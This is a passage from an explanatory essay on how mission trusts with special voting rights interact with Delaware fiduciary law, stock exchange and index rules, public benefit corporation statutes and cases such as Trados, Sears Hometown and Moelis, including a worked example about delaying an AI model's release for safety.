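Founders can also end their control by selling it, which a trust usually cannot do. Adams and Ferreira review theoretical work suggesting that special votes can make such sales easier. Suppose a founder believes a company is worth $12 billion and a buyer believes it is worth $10 billion. If the founder must sell half the company to transfer control, they disagree by $1 billion over the price. If a tenth is enough, they disagree by $200 million, which is easier to settle. A trust that may not sell its share cannot be bought out, but it also cannot sell control to a better holder, so it has a greater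 need for some other check.

### Renewal, outside review and removal

Periodic renewal provides a regular check but makes a right less likely to last for decades. If a right has a 90% chance of surviving each vote, and votes are held every seven years, it has only a 48% chance of lasting 49 years. Even at 95% per vote, the chance is 70%. Having the right continue unless people vote to end it would at least protect it from low turnout. Letting the trustees themselves decide whether to renew it would provide almost no check.

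Removal by a supermajority avoids regular votes and could still deal with a trust that nearly everybody thinks has failed. But even an 80% threshold might not protect a trust from investors who object to special shares on principle. At their 2026 meetings, an estimated 96% of outside votes at Alphabet and 85% at Meta supported equal voting rights. Those proposals had no chance of passing and concerned founders rather than trustees, so investors might vote differently on a real decision about a trust.

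Counting all ordinary shares, including those whose owners do not vote, would be safer. The votes for the Meta proposal equalled only about 60% of all Class A shares, which would fall short of a two-thirds threshold. If 85% of shares voted, a threshold of 80% of all shares would require 94% of the votes cast.

An outside reviewer could examine the trustees' conduct without asking investors to vote against their own financial interest. Reuters already takes outside advice on who chooses its trustees, but a reviewer could go further and publish a report every few years on how the trustees had used their votes. The reviewer would need access to private information and the power to replace trustees who had neglected the purpose. It could also lose interest or become friendly with the trustees, and somebody would have to choose it.

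Fisch and Solomon suggest a clause that ends a founder's special votes after a breach of fiduciary duty, though they know of no company that has adopted one. When a mission holder's trustees commit misconduct, it is better to dismiss them and keep the special voting right, because ending the right would remove the protection for the company's purpose.

The most promising combination is probably a right with no end date, trustees with fixed terms, and a regular outside review that can lead to their replacement. Ending the right could require the reviewer's consent and a supermajority of all ordinary shares. Investors could not then end the trust simply because a buyer offered a high price, but they could end it if the purpose had become impossible or pointless.

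## Stock exchange and index rules for unequal votes

A company that wants to list its shares must follow a stock exchange's rules as well as Delaware law, and it usually wants to be included in the indexes that large funds track. American exchanges once required one vote per share. They now let a company go public with almost any division of votes, but they limit how it can change its shareholders' voting rights afterwards.

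### Rule 19c-4 and its defeat

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had long required listed companies to give common stock one vote per share. In 1984, General Motors announced a second class with half a vote per share, and the exchange did not enforce its rule. It was already losing listings to Nasdaq, and expelling General Motors would have made that worse. In September 1986, the exchange filed *Proposed Rules Changes* (1986), asking the SEC to let it relax the rule.

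The SEC did not approve the request. In July 1988 it adopted Rule 19c-4, which barred every American exchange and Nasdaq from listing a company that reduced the voting rights of its existing common shareholders, even if the shareholders had voted for the change.

The SEC overrode shareholders' own votes because an insider could otherwise gain control of a company without paying shareholders for it. Suppose an insider owns 30 of a company's 100 shares and the public owns 70. The company offers to swap any share for a non-voting one that pays a higher dividend. A small shareholder's vote almost never decides anything, so it makes sense to take the dividend. But once the public has swapped 41 shares, the insider has 30 of the remaining 59 votes and controls the company.

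The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, challenged the rule and won. In *The Business Roundtable v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1990), the D.C. Circuit accepted the SEC's findings about such votes but held that the agency had exceeded its powers. The court said that Congress had let the SEC make sure shareholders were well informed when they voted, but that state law governed how a company divided power among them. It reasoned that if the SEC could set voting rights through listing rules, the agency could write a whole federal company law the same way.

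*Court Allows Unequal Voting Rights on Stock* (Los Angeles Times, 1990) quotes a shareholder adviser who called the ruling "a dark day in corporate governance". The court, however, had objected to the SEC imposing the rule, not to the rule itself, so the exchanges could still adopt something similar themselves, and they did.

### What a listed company may change

In December 1994 the SEC approved a common policy for the NYSE, the American Stock Exchange and Nasdaq. The policy, now Section 313 of the NYSE's manual and Nasdaq Rule 5640, bars a listed company from "disparately" reducing or restricting existing shareholders' votes through any corporate action or issue of stock. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval to Rule Changes* (1994) explains how the policy works in practice.

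| Company's action | Usual result |
|---|---|
| Going public with unequal votes | Allowed |
| Selling more of an existing supervoting class to raise money | Allowed |
| Creating a new class with fewer votes | Allowed |
| Creating a new class with more votes than any existing one | Barred |
| Offering higher dividends to shareholders who swap into lower-vote stock | Barred |
| Giving extra votes to long-term holders, or capping large holders' votes | Barred |

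The policy treats a first listing differently because the company has no public shareholders yet who could lose anything. New investors can account for the voting terms in the price they pay, but someone who bought a one-vote share years before the company created a ten-vote class could not.

The exchanges also agreed not to list a company that another exchange has expelled for breaking the policy. A Houston firefighters' pension fund wanted stricter rules, including a maximum ratio of ten votes to one and a guaranteed quarter of the board for the low-vote class. The SEC declined, reasoning that investors in dual-class companies know what they are buying.

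The policy protects shareholders less when a company issues a new class with fewer votes. In 1995 the NYSE let a listed company give its shareholders one non-voting share for each share they owned. Google later did essentially the same thing to keep its founders' control from weakening. Such an issue doesn't immediately reduce anyone's percentage of the vote, so the policy protects the votes shareholders already have but not their prospect of gaining more.

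### Board seats without a matching investment

The NYSE has applied the same policy to rights to elect directors. It generally lets an investor have board seats roughly in proportion to its share of the equity, but makes exceptions when a company has a good business reason.

Two of the exchange's 1996 rulings concerned companies in financial distress. In one, an investor would contribute between 32% and 64% of the equity, depending on how much stock other shareholders bought, and would elect four of seven directors. In the other, an investor offered $45 million for about 38% of the votes and the right to elect a board majority for five years. The company had contacted more than 95 possible investors and received no other proposal. The exchange allowed both deals. It noted that two-thirds of the second company's directors would have to resign, so they were not entrenching themselves.

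In a 1995 case, the exchange let a parent company give one class of a subsidiary's shares the right to elect 80% of the subsidiary's board, because a spin-off would otherwise have cost the parent more than $1 billion in tax. The parent then distributed that class to its own shareholders, so no single holder ended up with control.

The exchange was stricter in 1999. A controlling shareholder with about 56% of the votes wanted to swap one-vote preferred stock for new 30-vote shares, so that he would keep a majority when the company later issued stock for acquisitions. The exchange accepted that the acquisitions were a genuine purpose, but it rejected the swap because it was mainly meant to entrench him.

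These rulings would make it hard to add a mission share to a company that is already listed. A trust that invests nothing has no equity interest, so its proportionate number of board seats is zero. The company could argue that protecting its purpose is a good business reason, but in the 1996 cases the exchange was persuaded by the companies' urgent need for money. A company that creates the same share before going public faces no such test, so founders who want a mission holder to elect directors would do better to put the right in the charter before they list.

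### Controlled companies

Companies listed on the NYSE or Nasdaq must normally have a majority of independent directors, who have no significant relationship with the company's management or business. Independent directors must also oversee executive pay and director nominations. A "controlled company", in which one person, group or company holds more than half the votes for electing directors, can opt out of these requirements, but it still needs an independent audit committee.

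The exemption rests on the idea that a majority owner can look after its own investment. This reasoning is weaker for a founder with 60% of the votes and 13% of the equity, and it doesn't apply to a holder whose share has no economic value. Anthropic calls itself a controlled company in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and its founders' special share will carry 50.1% of the general votes.

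A mission trust that elects four of seven directors may not need the exemption. It can satisfy the ordinary rule by choosing four independent people, which it would probably want to do anyway. The nominating committee does not have to approve them, because both exchanges make an exception where someone outside the board has a legal right to nominate directors.

### Alibaba and the competition for listings

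Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, wanted to go public in Hong Kong with an arrangement closer to a mission share than to Google's ten-vote stock. A partnership of about 30 senior managers would nominate a majority of the board. Shareholders would vote on the nominees, but if they rejected one, the partnership could appoint someone else to serve until the next annual meeting. Changing this arrangement would take 95% of the votes cast. Alibaba said the partnership existed to preserve its mission and culture.

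Hong Kong required one share, one vote, and in 2013 its regulators refused to make an exception for Alibaba. The company listed on the NYSE instead and raised $25 billion in September 2014, then the largest public offering in history. The NYSE could accept Alibaba's voting structure because the company had no public shareholders yet. Under the 1994 policy, even after a foreign company lists, American exchanges also accept any voting structure that its home law does not prohibit.

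In April 2018 Hong Kong changed its rules to admit "innovative" companies with unequal votes. A company needed an expected market value of HK$40 billion, or HK$10 billion if it had annual revenue of at least HK$1 billion. The holders of the special shares had to be directors and together own at least 10% of the equity at listing. Shareholders would still elect the independent directors with one vote per share. Alibaba added a Hong Kong listing in November 2019, under a separate concession that let companies already listed abroad keep their structures.

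Britain and the European Union have also loosened their rules. In 2021 Britain opened its premium market to dual-class companies, but limited the extra votes to five years. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British listings, dropped that limit for individual holders in July 2024. A European Union directive adopted that October requires member states to let companies use multiple-vote shares when they first join certain growth markets. The directive gave states until December 5, 2026 to change their laws.

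| | Hong Kong (2018) | United Kingdom (2024) | European Union (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on votes per share | Ten | None | Member states must limit the effect of the extra votes, for example with a maximum ratio |
| When the extra votes end | On death, incapacity, transfer or leaving the board | No fixed date for individuals; ten years for institutions | Each member state may decide |
| Institutional holders | Not allowed | Allowed if they invested before listing | No special rule |

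Hong Kong lost an enormous listing because of a voting rule and then relaxed the rule, which is good evidence that exchanges compete on voting rules. Competition also helps explain why the American exchanges never adopted the seven-year limit that institutional investors requested in 2018, since an exchange that imposed one alone would risk losing founders to its rival.

The newer rules suit founders much better than mission trusts. A trust with no economic stake could not meet Hong Kong's 10% requirement or serve as a director. In Britain, a trust would probably count as an institution and lose its extra votes after ten years, while a founder could keep them for life. This is backwards if the aim is to protect a purpose beyond the founder's lifetime. The EU directive covers votes per share at general meetings, so the right to elect particular directors depends mostly on each country's company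 law.

### How Snap provoked the index providers

Snap went further than Google or Facebook when it listed on the NYSE in March 2017 by selling non-voting shares to the public, which the exchange's rules allowed. Investors who disliked the terms could refuse to buy, but a fund that tracks an index must buy whatever the index contains. Such funds managed $5.7 trillion at the time, according to Financial Advisor.

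The Council of Institutional Investors and others therefore lobbied the index providers to exclude non-voting shares (Davis Polk, *S&P Dow Jones reopens its indices to companies with multiple share classes*, 2023). The three main providers responded in different ways.

S&P Dow Jones Indices announced in July 2017 that it would admit no more companies with multiple share classes to the S&P 500 or its indexes of smaller companies. Simpson Thacher's *S&P Dow Jones Reverses Course on Index Eligibility* (2023) points out that the ban applied even to companies whose share classes gave investors equal votes. Existing members with multiple classes, such as Alphabet and Facebook, could stay. According to JD Supra, companies barred from these indexes could still join S&P's broader Total Market Index.

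FTSE Russell, which runs the Russell indexes, chose a minimum. Unrestricted shareholders, roughly the investing public, must hold at least 5% of a company's votes. Snap's public shareholders had none. If the public owns a fraction f of the equity in one-vote shares, and insiders own the rest in shares with k votes each, the company passes when

f / (f + k(1 − f)) ≥ 0.05, which means f ≥ 0.05k / (0.95 + 0.05k).

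A company meets FTSE Russell's minimum voting rights hurdle only if the public owns at least 34.5% of its equity when insider shares carry ten votes each, or 51.3% when they carry 20. In *Minimum Voting Rights Hurdle* (2023), FTSE Russell also promises to publish an annual list of companies in which the public has 25% of the votes or less.

MSCI considered giving companies with unequal votes less weight in its main indexes. In 2018 it decided against this and created a separate set of indexes that took voting rights into account.

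In April 2023, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2023) ended its ban and made all companies with multiple share classes eligible if they met its other criteria. According to Sustainable Investor's *S&P Queried over Dual-class Decision*, S&P told a trade newspaper that such companies were part of the market investors could buy. Chief Investment Officer's *CII Opposes Admitting Dual-Class Stock to S&P Indexes* reports that the Council was "surprised and disappointed".

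There is little evidence that the S&P 500's ban on companies with several share classes discouraged founders from choosing unequal votes while it lasted. Most of the large multi-class companies in MSCI's study of returns went public between 2019 and 2021, when they knew they could not join the index. Some might have chosen equal votes if every index provider had excluded multi-class companies, but no provider could arrange that alone.

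### Faster entry for very large companies

In 2026 index providers had to decide how quickly to admit companies such as SpaceX, which would be enormous on their first day of trading but might sell only a small part of their stock.

Nasdaq changed the rules for its Nasdaq-100 index in May. According to the investment consultant Callan, a new company that ranks among the 40 largest can now enter after 15 trading days, and it no longer needs to have 10% of its shares available to the public. To compensate, Nasdaq limits the company's weight to three times the value of its publicly available shares. A company worth $1 trillion with $50 billion of stock available would count as if it were worth $150 billion.

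FTSE Russell went further and adopted a rule that lets the largest listings enter after five trading days. According to Yoshimoto and McCarthy in *Faster large-cap entry to the Russell*, it kept the 5% minimum for both public shares and public votes. FTSE Russell explains that a company below either minimum can still enter if it is expected to reach 5% within 12 months because agreements that stop early investors from selling will have expired.

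The exception could matter for companies such as SpaceX, where Elon Musk was expected to hold 82% of the votes, leaving 18% for everyone else. The public would need to hold about 28% of that 18% to reach the minimum, and early investors who cannot yet sell their shares don't count as the public.

S&P considered similar changes, including shortening the wait from 12 months to six and dropping the profitability test for the largest companies. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that S&P rejected them in June. SpaceX must therefore wait a year to join the S&P 500 because it is newly public, not because of Musk's votes.

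None of these tests would detect a mission share that elects most of the board but has no general votes. FTSE Russell adds up votes across all of a company's shares, so a trust's single share would add little or nothing to the total. If every other share had one vote, the company would pass with only 5% of its stock in public hands, even though the public could not choose most of its directors. S&P's old ban would probably have excluded the same company merely for having a second class of shares.

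An index provider could bring back such a ban without asking a court or the company's shareholders. If it excluded the company, the trust's share would stay valid, but the company's stock would lose some buyers, giving other shareholders a financial reason to want the trust gone.

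## Whom a director elected by one class must serve

Under Delaware law, a director elected by one class owes the same duties as every other director, to the corporation and its stockholders as a whole. A trust or investor with the right to elect a director therefore cannot require that director to put its interests first. In 2013 the Court of Chancery applied this principle to the sale of Trados, a translation-software company, in which the common stockholders received nothing.

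### How the Trados money was divided

Venture-capital firms began investing in Trados in 2000. They bought preferred stock with a liquidation preference, which entitled them to a set sum from any sale before the common stockholders received anything. Unpaid dividends of 8% a year increased that sum. Four of the firms could also designate directors, and their designees held five of the board's seven seats.

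Trados's revenue grew, but not fast enough for these investors. Laster (2013), in *In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation*, explained that venture-capital firms usually hope for ten times their money within five years, so they often sell a company that is profitable but growing slowly and spend their time on a better one. In 2004 the Trados board hired a new chief executive, Joseph Campbell, and adopted a bonus plan that would pay senior managers a percentage of the price if the company were sold.

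A competitor, SDL, bought Trados for $60 million in July 2005.

| Recipient | Without the bonus plan | Actual payment |
|---|---|---|
| Senior managers, under the plan | $0 | $7.8 million |
| Preferred stockholders | $57.9 million | $52.2 million |
| Common stockholders | $2.1 million | $0 |

The plan reduced the preferred stockholders' payout by about 10% and the common stockholders' payout to zero. With the plan in place, the common stockholders would have received money only if the price had exceeded about $66.5 million. An investor who owned 5% of the common stock sued, arguing that the directors should have kept Trados independent and tried to make those shares worth something.

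### Why six of the seven directors had a conflict

Preferred stockholders can prefer a sale that hurts the common stockholders even when the buyer pays a fair price for the whole company. In an example Laster borrowed from the law professors Brian Broughman and Jesse Fried, a start-up's preferred stockholders are entitled to the first $50 million. In a year the company will be worth either $90 million or nothing, with equal probability, and a buyer offers $45 million today.

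| Decision | Preferred stockholders | Common stockholders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell now | $45 million | $0 | $45 million |
| Continue (average result) | $25 million | $20 million | $45 million |

Three of the Trados directors were partners in venture-capital firms that held preferred stock. They owed duties to their funds as well as to Trados, and under Delaware law a director's duty to one does not weaken the duty to the other. A fourth director, Joseph Prang, owned preferred stock through his own investment firm. Campbell received $2.34 million from the bonus plan and a job at SDL. The company's co-founder, Jochen Hummel, received about $1.1 million. He had complained about the plan's conditions shortly before the sale, and his share of the plan rose from 12% to 14%.

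The remaining director, Klaus-Dieter Laidig, also got his seat through a venture-capital firm, but he was an outside consultant who did a little paid work for it. The plaintiff did not challenge his independence. Section 144(d)(3) of the Delaware Code now provides that a director's designation or election by an interested party is not, by itself, evidence of a conflict. A trust can therefore elect independent directors, but a trustee who also sits on the company's board may face the same divided loyalty as the partners in investment firms who sat on Trados's board.

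### Why the defendants still won

Because most of the board had a conflict of interest, the directors had to prove that the sale was entirely fair. The court considers fair dealing (how the directors timed, negotiated and approved the sale) and fair price, then makes one overall judgement. The directors' honest belief that the deal was fair is not enough to meet the test.

The evidence on fair dealing was unfavorable to the directors. They had not set up a committee to represent the common stockholders, obtained an outside opinion on fairness, or asked the common stockholders for a separate vote. Laidig said in his deposition that the board had never discussed the difference between common and preferred stock. At trial he changed his account, and Laster did not believe the new version.

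The directors won on the issue of price. Their valuation expert used Campbell's optimistic business plan and estimated that an independent Trados would have been worth $51.9 million, well below the preferred stockholders' claim. The plaintiff's expert reached $75.6 million, but he had changed the weight he gave each valuation method after criticism, and he defended the new weights as a "feels right sort of thing". Laster also found that existing investors would not put in more money, and that Trados was unlikely to grow fast enough for its value to exceed the preference and its 8% dividends.

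The common stock had therefore been worth nothing before the sale, so receiving nothing for it left its holders no worse off. The directors had to go through a five-day trial because their process was poor, but on these facts the poor process was not a separate breach of duty. They might have lost a narrower case about the bonus plan. Laster thought they would have struggled to justify how it divided the last few million dollars, but the plaintiff had not sought damages on that basis.

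### What a director owes the electing class

Laster held that directors must maximise the corporation's long-term value for its residual claimants, who own whatever remains after it has met its contractual obligations. These are normally the common stockholders. The board must respect the preferred stock's special rights but has no duty to make them more valuable. Where it has discretion, it should generally favour the common stock.

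Laster rejected the view that a board elected by preferred stockholders may promote the preferred stock at the common stock's expense. Some scholars had read an earlier Delaware case, *Orban v. Field*, as allowing this, and their view makes some sense because investors bargain for board seats to protect themselves. Under Laster's approach, however, investors who want a particular protection must obtain it by contract, because a board seat carries duties to everyone.

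Other scholars wanted directors to maximise the combined value of the common and preferred stock. In Broughman and Fried's example, directors following that rule would be indifferent between selling and continuing, while Laster's rule would favour continuing. Laster objected that if directors must count the preferred stockholders' contractual claims, they have no clear reason to leave out those of creditors, employees or customers. Directors weighing that many interests would be hard to hold to account.

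The same reasoning limits what a mission trust can expect from its directors in an ordinary corporation. They must honour any veto that the charter gives the trust. Where the trust has no veto, they must use their own judgement and may not simply follow the wishes of the trust or of a majority of the stockholders.

### What a director may tell the electing holder

A trust that elects directors also needs to know what is happening inside the company. Jason Kalisman was a director of Morgans Hotel Group and a founding member of OTK, its largest stockholder, with 13.9% of the stock. In March 2013, OTK announced that it would nominate seven candidates for the eight-member board. The other directors then prepared a deal to transfer a Miami Beach hotel to companies that one of them controlled, and told Kalisman that nothing was under way. He learned of the deal the day before the vote, in an email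 with eleven documents attached. He sued and asked to see the legal advice the company had received.

Laster (2013), in *Kalisman, et al. v. Friedman, et al*, ruled that a board cannot choose which directors see its information, including its lawyers' advice. He recognised three exceptions:

- The director may have agreed to limits beforehand.
- The board may openly set up a special committee with its own lawyers.
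- The director and the company may already be in such open conflict that the director can no longer expect to be a client of the board's lawyers.

The last two exceptions applied to Kalisman only from March 30, when the other directors openly excluded him.

Laster added that when everyone understands that a director represents a stockholder, that stockholder is "generally entitled to the same information as the director". He did not have to decide the point, because Kalisman had promised not to pass privileged material to OTK. *Must Designated Directors Keep A Secret?* (2013), a legal commentary published soon afterwards, noted that Laster's statement seemed to conflict with a 1993 Delaware decision.

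A later case shows that this entitlement is uncertain. A director of the gene-sequencing company Illumina gave confidential and privileged material to the investor Carl Icahn's funds, which used it to draft a lawsuit against other directors. In January 2024, the Court of Chancery ruled that the director had no right to share it, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Limits on Sharing Confidential Information with Activists*. The court acknowledged that Delaware has no bright-line rule.

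As the law firm Morris James describes it, the argument for letting a director share information with a stockholder is that a director who also manages the stockholder has only "one brain" and cannot separate what they learn in each job. This argument is stronger for a trustee who sits on the company's board than for an independent director elected by the trust. The independent director is less likely to have a conflict but has a weaker claim to share information. A trust that prefers independent directors should therefore obtain its own written right to information, with rules on how it may use it.

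### How PBC law changes the question

In a public benefit corporation, every director, including those the ordinary stockholders elect, must weigh the mission. The directors the trust elects still owe it no special duty, but they no longer have to justify each step towards the mission by its effect on long-term profits.

Section 365 of the Delaware Code protects a balancing decision that is informed, disinterested and within the bounds of sound judgement. Owning the company's stock does not by itself make a director interested.

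The statute also limits directors' liability for damages. A charter cannot shield directors from damages for disloyalty, but under section 365(c), a failure to balance the interests properly does not count as disloyalty or bad faith for this purpose if the director has no conflict of interest, unless the charter provides otherwise. The founders of a PBC could reverse that default and expose directors to damages for neglecting the mission, though they might then struggle to recruit directors.

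Members of the public cannot enforce the balance, because under section 365(b) the PBC provisions create no duty to the people the company affects or is supposed to benefit. An injured customer could still sue over a defective product, but not on the ground that the directors gave safety too little weight.

This restriction is defensible because, if everyone affected by a company could sue, directors might face one lawsuit for closing a polluting factory and another for keeping it open. But it leaves enforcement to stockholders, who often have the most to gain if the company neglects its public benefit.

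Section 367 requires stockholders to hold at least 2% of the shares to sue, but at a listed company $2 million worth of stock is also enough. The two thresholds are equal when the company is worth $100 million. At a PBC worth $10 billion, an investor could sue with 0.02% of the stock if the company is listed, but if it is private, the required 2% would be worth about $200 million. Going public therefore makes it much easier to challenge a PBC's directors, whether for neglecting the mission or for sacrificing too much profit to it.

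Stockholders also receive a report at least every two years on the company's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, and its results. A trust that holds a single share would receive it too. The company does not have to publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it to.

### Whether the holder itself owes duties

Stockholders can usually vote in their own interest. The preferred stockholders of Trados did nothing wrong by voting for a sale that benefited them, even though their partners who sat on the board had a conflict. *The Lost History of Transaction-Specific Control* (Pollman and Will, 2025) describes controlling stockholders as the exception, and even they owe fiduciary duties only in limited circumstances.

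Edward Lampert, the majority stockholder of Sears Hometown and Outlet Stores, tested those limits when a committee of independent directors planned to liquidate the company's unprofitable Hometown business and keep its Outlet stores, which it estimated would be worth $9.58 a share. Lampert thought the plan was too optimistic. According to Quimbee's *In re Sears Hometown and Outlet Stores, Inc. Stockholder Litigation*, he changed the bylaws to require a supermajority board vote and a 30-day delay before any liquidation. He also replaced two of the committee's three members, as Mondaq's *Chancery Clarifies Controlling Stockholder Fiduciary Duties in Sears Litigation* recounts, and then bought out the other stockholders in a deal he negotiated with the remaining member.

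In January 2024, Laster held that a controlling stockholder who uses its votes to change the status quo owes duties, though lighter ones than a director's. According to Young Conaway's *In re Sears Hometown and Outlet Stores, Inc. Stockholder Litigation*, the controller must not intentionally harm the company or its minority stockholders, and must not be grossly negligent. A director must actively promote the company's interests.

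The court reviews such a vote with enhanced scrutiny, which is stricter than ordinary deference but more lenient than entire fairness. According to Jones Day's *Delaware Court of Chancery Clarifies Controlling Stockholders Fiduciary Duties* (2024), the controller must show that it acted in good faith for a legitimate objective, had a reasonable basis for thinking action was necessary, and chose reasonable means. Lampert passed because he genuinely believed the liquidation would destroy value. But he failed the entire fairness test for the buyout, and the court awarded the other stockholders more than $18 million, as Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Holds Stockholder Conduct Did Not Breach Fiduciary Duties* reports.

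A controlling stockholder owes no such duty when it votes against a proposal, refuses to sell its shares or declines to vote. A mission trust therefore takes less legal risk by withholding consent to a merger than by dismissing directors who are about to approve one. Dechert's *Delaware Court of Chancery Identifies Fiduciary Duties and Standard of Review* notes that the court did not decide how it would review a change made on a "clear day", when there is no immediate dispute. A court might therefore defer more to a trust that replaces a director at a routine annual election.

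### Control through the power to elect a board majority

In March 2025, Delaware's legislature added a definition of a controlling stockholder to section 144. The definition covers a holder who can elect a board majority, so a trust that elects four of seven directors meets it. A trust that elects three meets it only if it has another source of control, such as a third of the votes combined with managerial authority that makes it as powerful as a majority owner.

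In *Contract Rights and Control*, Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2025) support counting a contractual right to choose most of the board as control, but they think the definition of a controller is too narrow. A stockholder that elects few or no directors could still have a contract that lets it make decisions in the board's place. They would treat that stockholder as a controller when it uses that power.

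Being a controlling stockholder matters most when the company does business with the controller or gives it a benefit that other stockholders do not share. Unless the deal would take the company private, section 144 protects it from fiduciary challenge if a committee of at least two disinterested directors approves it, a majority of the votes cast by disinterested stockholders approves it, or the controller shows that it was fair. A going-private deal needs both approvals unless it is fair.

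The amended section also frees controlling stockholders from paying damages for carelessness. A trust that was grossly negligent in dismissing directors might therefore breach the duty Laster identified in *Sears Hometown* without owing damages, though a court could perhaps still reverse the dismissal.

The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld the amendments in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group* in February 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds DGCL 144 Amendments*. The court held that the legislature had not unlawfully taken away the Court of Chancery's power to do equity, and that the legislature could apply the new rules to claims that arose before they passed, according to Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*.

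### Delaying a profitable AI model

Suppose a trust elects four of the seven directors of an AI company that is ready to release a new model. A six-month delay for more safety work would cost the company $150 million in profit but reduce the chance of a serious accident from 4% to 2%. An accident would cost the company $5 billion and other people $50 billion, and those people could recover none of their losses from the company.

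On average, the delay would save the company 2% of $5 billion, or $100 million, but its stockholders would still lose $50 million overall. The delay would save everyone else $1 billion.

If the company is a PBC whose charter names AI safety as a public benefit, the four directors may delay the release. They should read the test results, hear from the managers, consider alternatives such as a limited release, and record how they weighed the cost to stockholders. A stockholder with enough shares could sue, but would probably lose if the directors were informed and had no personal interest in the outcome. A sensible person could easily accept a $50 million loss to prevent $1 billion of expected harm.

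In an ordinary corporation, directors who accepted those figures could not lawfully delay the release for the public's sake. They would knowingly be giving up stockholders' money for a benefit that never returns to the company. A court could treat that as disloyalty, and the charter cannot excuse directors from damages for disloyalty.

They could still delay if they honestly believed it would pay. The delay breaks even for stockholders when it reduces the chance of an accident by

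$150 million / $5 billion = 3 percentage points.

Nobody can estimate such a risk precisely. If the directors reasonably concluded that the reduction was four percentage points, the delay would be worth $200 million to the company and cost $150 million. They could also count lost customers and new regulation. Under the business judgement rule, the deferential test that courts usually apply, a court would ask whether the directors were informed, disinterested and acting in good faith, and whether the decision had a rational business purpose. It would not substitute its own estimate of the risk.

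The two kinds of company would often reach the same decision, but they differ when directors expect the public to gain and stockholders to lose.

| Why the four directors delay | PBC | Ordinary corporation |
|---|---|---|
| They believe it will increase the company's long-term value | Lawful | Lawful |
| They expect stockholders to lose, but by much less than the public gains | Lawful if they weigh both | Probably a breach of duty |
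| The trust told them to, and they made no inquiry | Outside section 365's protection | Probably a breach of duty |
| They own shares in a competitor that would benefit | They would probably have to prove it was fair | They would probably have to prove it was fair |

If the four directors were also trustees with a duty to put safety first, stockholders of the ordinary corporation would have a better argument that the directors were not disinterested. The trustees could answer that they gain nothing personally from the delay. *Trados* does not settle this, because the funds there stood to receive money. Electing directors who are not trustees would largely avoid the problem.

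The PBC's directors could also decide to release the model at once. They might reasonably give more weight to the patients and businesses that would benefit from it, or doubt the accident estimate. Section 365 would protect that decision equally, and the trust, holding only one share, could not sue over it.

The trust could, however, remove the four directors and elect others who might delay the release. If it did so to stop an imminent release, a court would probably apply the *Sears Hometown* test. If the company were a PBC, the trust could cite the charter's safety purpose as its legitimate objective. In an ordinary corporation, the trust would be much safer if it could show, as Lampert did, that it was trying to protect the company from harm.

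## Veto rights by contract after the Moelis case

A mission holder that cannot choose most of the directors may still be able to block particular decisions through the charter or a stockholder agreement, which is a contract with the company. In February 2024, the Delaware Court of Chancery struck down most of a stockholder agreement at the investment bank Moelis & Company, ruling that its terms belonged in the charter. The legislature changed the law that summer. In January 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the ruling without deciding whether the agreement had broken the old law.

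### What Ken Moelis could block

Ken Moelis founded the bank Moelis & Company in 2007 and took it public in April 2014. The day before trading began, he and three entities he controlled signed an agreement with the company. It required the board to get Moelis's prior written approval for 18 kinds of action (Laster, 2024, *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*).

| Subject | Decisions that needed approval |
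|---|---|
| Money | Debt, investments or new lines of business above $20 million; the annual budget and business plan; most dividends |
| Shares | New stock carrying 3% or more of the votes; any preferred stock; a "rights plan" to deter a hostile buyer |
| People | Appointing or removing senior officers |
| Structure | Mergers, a sale of the company, liquidation or bankruptcy; changes to the charter, the bylaws, the underlying partnership's agreement, the company's name or its financial year |
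| Dealings | Material contracts, transactions with insiders, and starting or settling important lawsuits |

Moelis was himself a senior officer, so on Laster's reading the board needed his permission to dismiss him. The company's lawyer said nobody had intended that.

The agreement also let Moelis name candidates for a majority of the board. The company had to nominate them and make reasonable efforts to get them elected, and the board had to recommend them to stockholders. If one of his directors left, the board had to appoint a replacement he chose. The board could not grow beyond 11 seats without his consent. Every committee had to include his directors in proportion to their seats on the board.

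These terms mattered more as Moelis sold shares. He controlled 96.8% of the votes after the listing but only 40.4% by the time of the ruling, when he owned about 6.5% of the equity and had rights to more. He would keep all his contract rights as long as he was alive, worked at the bank, held about 4.5 million shares and a 5% stake, and had no serious criminal conviction. After falling below the share threshold, he could keep a veto over the choice of chief executive and the right to name a quarter of the directors until his holding had halved again.

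### Why the terms belonged in the charter

Section 141(a) gives the board authority to manage a company except where the DGCL or the charter provides otherwise. A West Palm Beach firefighters' pension fund that owned shares in the bank argued that the agreement took this authority away from the board and that neither the DGCL nor the charter provided for it.

The company replied that every contract limits a board. If a company agrees to buy from only one supplier, for example, its directors can no longer choose another. Moelis argued that if a court struck down its agreement, the court would have no principled reason to uphold any other contract.

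Laster thought courts could tell the difference by first asking whether a term belonged to an ordinary commercial bargain or to the company's internal governance. A bank's loan agreement, for example, may treat the payment of a dividend as a default. This restricts the board, but the contract's purpose is the loan, and the restriction protects its repayment. Moelis's agreement involved no loan, purchase or service, and its purpose was to give him control.

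He also considered who had signed the agreement, whether the board could end it, and whether a court would enforce it by awarding damages or by ordering compliance. None of these factors was decisive alone, but in Moelis they all supported treating the agreement as a governance arrangement. The only parties were the company, its founder and his affiliates, and the board could not end the agreement.

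For governance terms, Laster then applied a test from *Abercrombie v. Davies*, a 1956 case about stockholders who had agreed to make their directors vote as a block. A term fails if it removes the directors' duty to use their own judgement "in a very substantial way". Taken together, the 18 approval rights failed the test because the board could do almost nothing without Moelis's approval. Laster did not decide whether a shorter list would have passed.

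| Term | Ruling in 2024 |
|---|---|
| The 18 approval rights, taken together | Invalid |
| The board must recommend Moelis's candidates | Invalid |
| The board must replace a departing candidate with another of his choice | Invalid |
| The board may not exceed 11 seats without his consent | Invalid |
| His candidates must have proportionate committee seats | Invalid |
| Moelis may name candidates for a majority of seats | Valid on its face |
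| The company must nominate them | Valid on its face |
| The company must make reasonable efforts to get them elected | Valid on its face |

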